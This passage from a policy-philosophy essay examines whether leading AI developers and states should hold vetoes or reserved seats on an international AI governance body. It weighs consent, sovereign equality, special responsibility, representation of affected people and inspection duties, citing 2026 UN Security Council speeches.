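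The companies sounded more willing to accept limits. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again, according to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026). Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, as The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports. Each promise leaves the decision with the company, so neither shows that OpenAI or Anthropic would obey a majority of other members. But a company that says it can slow down alone can hardly claim to need a veto before accepting any restraint.

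Companies may not have a choice about joining a safety body. Austin (2026) recounts in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that Trump threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. The government could use the same power to make them join.

### Consent when the leaders made the alternative worse

Suppose that, on a scale of how well off they are, countries without leading developers would be at 60 if nobody were racing to build more powerful AI, at 20 in an unregulated race, and at 40 under a governance body that gave the leading developers and states vetoes. These countries would be better off accepting the body than facing an unregulated race. But the leaders would be asking for a privilege in return for undoing half of the damage they were causing.

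How much this matters depends on whether the leaders can stop racing. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that they can. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called the race "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves", but added that nobody should count on the companies to slow down. French officials had scheduled him to speak before Altman and Amodei, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), so he was answering what the industry had been saying for some time, not the two executives' speeches that day.

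Bengio's argument is stronger when applied to the companies together than to any one of them. A developer that slows down alone makes its own models safer, but it can't stop a competitor from overtaking it. That excuse for not slowing down gets weaker as more of the leaders negotiate together. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic jointly asked for reserved seats, they could blame Chinese developers for part of the race, but not one another. If the United States and China negotiated together, they could blame almost no one else for it.

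A country's consent counts for less if the leaders obtained it through deliberate threats than if the country agreed because of a danger they created as a side effect. Forethought's project would cut off AI trade with countries that attacked its members or trained very large models without permission. That penalty is defensible even against a country that never agreed to it, because those actions put others at risk. It would be much harder to defend sanctions against a country simply for refusing to join a council where two rivals held all the votes. If the country later signed, its signature would be little evidence that the council was fair.

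Buchanan and Keohane take a similar view of weak democracies in the World Trade Organization. Staying out would hurt these countries so much that their membership is "hardly voluntary", and consent normally has to be substantially voluntary to make an institution legitimate. But they don't conclude that weak countries should stay out, because powerful states generally threaten them less inside an institution than when acting without one.

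Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it, perhaps by reaffirming its treaty from time to time. They would not require every state to consent, because that would let tyrannies decide whether an institution was legitimate. A permanent veto is hard to reconcile with continuing consent, since members that come to oppose the veto may have no remedy except to leave.

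Buchanan and Keohane do make an exception for an institution that fails one of their tests. It might still be legitimate if no acceptable alternative exists, doing without it would be bad enough, and it has the means and will to correct the fault. The danger from advanced AI could well be bad enough. But a leader that can block amendments can also block the correction, so this exception supports a veto that expires automatically much better than a permanent one.

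For states, then, the original argument supports only a narrower conclusion. If a body could prevent a catastrophe and a state that nobody can compel would otherwise stay out, the other states have good reason to give that state a limited and temporary veto, though they still have grounds to complain about the arrangement.

### Sovereign equality

Article 2 of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members, although other articles give five of them a veto. On this principle, a weak state can claim an equal vote without any special merit. China and Russia both appealed to the independence of states in the September meeting. According to Business Standard's *For humanity's sake, please control the AI we created*, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology and warned against "digital hegemony". According to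 Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and any talks to be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Consensus would give every state a veto. Both governments have permanent seats with vetoes on the Security Council, so neither applies the principle everywhere.

Critics point out that giving each state one vote treats people unequally. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion, so a Tuvaluan would count for about 140,000 times as much as an Indian. Buchanan and Keohane object that many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, and that a government without legitimacy has none to pass on to an international body. Both objections weaken the case for one vote per state, but neither favours the countries with the best AI. Weighting votes by population would help India more than the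 United States, and counting only democracies would exclude China.

### Special responsibility

Leading states may also have duties that other states don't. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in September that the countries with the highest capacity in frontier AI should exchange information and agree on common guardrails, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Xi Jinping accepted part of this when he met Trump on 24 September, saying that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

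Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The warning applies less to the leading AI states and companies, because they are creating much of the danger and can also reduce it.

But a duty to prevent harm supports the power to act, and a veto is a power to stop others from acting. A fire brigade needs the right to drive through red lights, but not the right to keep other fire engines away from a fire, even when its own station is burning. Special responsibility might therefore justify asking leaders to pay more, share more information or submit to stricter inspections, but it doesn't entitle them to block a rule that everyone else considers necessary.

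### A say for the people AI affects

Bengio also told the Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". Erman and Furendal state this principle more exactly in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, where they hold that governance is democratic to the extent that the people it affects have a direct or indirect say on equal terms. They would apply this to the goals of AI governance as well as the means, because a body can effectively carry out an agenda that most people had no part in choosing.

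The principle is hard to apply to a technology that affects nearly everyone. Buchanan and Keohane think global democracy is not feasible for now, because there is no worldwide political community and no structure through which people could control global institutions. They also worry that democratic governments neglect foreigners. They would therefore require an institution to publish usable information, give reasons for its controversial decisions, and let outsiders dispute its goals and whom it answers to. They add that an institution can have plenty of accountability of the wrong kind. The World Bank, for example, has traditionally answered to its largest donors.

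This openness would be difficult for an AI body, because publishing a test of a model's ability to help make a biological weapon could be dangerous. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. Taken strictly, the comparison would count against any AI body that keeps findings secret. A reasonable substitute would be to let independent inspectors with security clearances examine the secret findings, and to publish their overall judgement.

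People who think those affected by AI should have a say can sometimes support a veto, but they would give it to different parties. Sahoo and colleagues propose a veto held partly by communities that could suffer from a harmful use of AI. These communities have a claim because of what they could lose, whereas a leading developer's claim depends on what it could do if it didn't get its way.

### Whether companies qualify

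Companies have a weak claim under all these principles. They are not sovereign. Their special responsibility gives them duties but does not entitle them to votes, and AI affects their owners and employees no more than it affects many other people.

According to Erman and Furendal, AI companies have epistemic authority, because people rely on their knowledge, and market authority, because their economic strength influences governments. Neither gives them the right to decide for others. That right comes only from authorisation, either directly through an election or indirectly through delegation by an elected body. The International Committee of the Red Cross received a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor humanitarian law, but governments usually delegate such tasks to organisations with a moral mission. Erman and Furendal think companies can still promote transparency and accountability,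 provided they are not merely advertising their good intentions.

A board created by Congress, like the one Thomas designed, would get its power from a democratic source, although its industry governors would still speak for the industry. The International Labour Organization is an international precedent. Its Governing Body has 28 government members, 14 employers' members and 14 workers' members. Employers vote as a class, with no veto and the same number of votes as workers.

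Altman's speech to the Security Council is hard to reconcile with a veto for his own company. He said "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that governments accountable to their people had to shape them. He also warned that anyone who claimed to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else", according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026).

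Some reports attributed a single position to the two chief executives. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* says both rejected domination by one company or country, but it quotes only Altman to that effect. It quotes Amodei as saying that managing the risks is "bigger than any one company". Opposing control by one company or country would still allow a council of two states or a club of three companies. However, IT之家 reports that Altman went further and said that the strongest models and the power that comes with them should not be concentrated in a few hands. That is also an argument against small privileged groups, including any that OpenAI belongs to.

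Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the UN Security Council that governments "cannot outsource to private companies" the basic duty to protect people (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He still wanted governments to work with industry. His position is compatible with company seats on a board that advises or sets technical standards, but not with a company veto over public safety rules.

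### A voice for expertise, a veto only for power

A developer's knowledge of its own models is a good reason to hear from it. Suppose a board is considering a safety test, and a developer's engineers show that the test fails a third of harmless models. If their evidence is good, the other members can change the test, so the developer would need a veto only if it failed to persuade them.

Some members of a technical board may not understand the evidence, but there are better remedies for this risk than a veto. The board could be required to answer technical objections in writing, and independent specialists could check a disputed test before it takes effect.

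Much of what a board decides isn't technical. Austin quotes Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He told the Security Council that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. The two statements are compatible if he meant lesser harms in the first. Engineers may be the best people to estimate such risks, but they have no special authority to decide which ones are acceptable.

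A leader might also want a veto to protect its secrets from inspectors. Other members have secrets too, so this is a reason to give every member the same narrow protection rather than give one member a general veto.

The remaining argument for giving the leader a reserved seat or veto is its power, since the body needs the leader and the leader can refuse to take part. The other members may have to make concessions for this reason, but they shouldn't treat them as the leader's right. They should concede no more than it takes to bring the leader in, and end the concessions when its refusal would no longer matter.

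### The case that the public is absent

Austin's article, published by Tech Policy Press on 12 October 2026, argues that a few executives and officials are deciding in private how to govern AI. The White House accord approved regular meetings between the companies on safety standards, but the administration can still threaten to use competition law against coordination it dislikes. Andrew Ferguson, whose agency is investigating several of the signatories, joined the task force that manages the government's relations with them. Austin considers SAFA no more democratic than the government's improvised approach. She wants any lasting structure to be representative, transparent and accountable.

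She cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. These figures show that many Americans want more caution, but not who they think should sit on a governing body. The polls also don't cover people in other countries.

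Elected governments also sometimes act against opinion polls without being undemocratic. Austin's stronger argument is that Congress has not chosen this arrangement and voters can't easily hold anyone responsible for bargains made in private.

### Seats for others, and duties for the leaders

Nguyen and colleagues propose seats for allied governments as well as public-interest seats. The allied seats would bring in democracies whose consent matters under Buchanan and Keohane's standard. But rich democracies may have more interests in common with the leaders than with poorer countries. Buchanan and Keohane warn that answering only to democracies could even hurt the world's poorest people, many of whom live outside democracies. A body that makes rules for the whole world would need some seats for countries outside the alliance.

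Workers have a good claim to seats on a body that deals with automation or conditions inside AI companies. Engineers at a leading developer may know about safety problems that managers would prefer not to disclose, while call-centre staff may lose their jobs to its products. A single workers' seat could not represent both groups well. Workers have a weaker claim on a panel that only tests whether a model can help design a virus.

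Public-interest seats raise the problem of who decides what the public interest is. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* points out that the term has no universal definition, and argues that the public must be able to contest decisions made in its name. That would be easier if the seat rotated among campaigning organisations, with an open process for objecting to nominees, than if one organisation held it permanently.

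Citizens' assemblies, which bring ordinary people together to deliberate, do not require choosing an organisation. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore argues for including the public directly. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists existing efforts to channel public opinion into policy, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI. A global assembly of 100 people, with places allocated by population, would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. The American government would be very unlikely to let such an assembly bind it, but the assembly could still recommend how much risk to accept, and the governing body could be required to reply in public.

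None of these seats would limit a veto, but duties attached to the veto could. A state with a veto might have to open its largest data centres to inspectors, and a company with a reserved seat might have to report every serious incident and carry the liability insurance that Bengio wants for developers.

Buchanan and Keohane's account of accountability helps distinguish real duties from nominal ones. It requires a standard, information about whether the duty's holder has met it, and a penalty if the holder has not. A leader's veto could block the penalty. If a state could refuse an inspection and then veto the consequences, its compliance would be voluntary. To prevent this, the founding treaty could suspend the veto automatically once independent inspectors reported a refusal, and restore it when they were given access.
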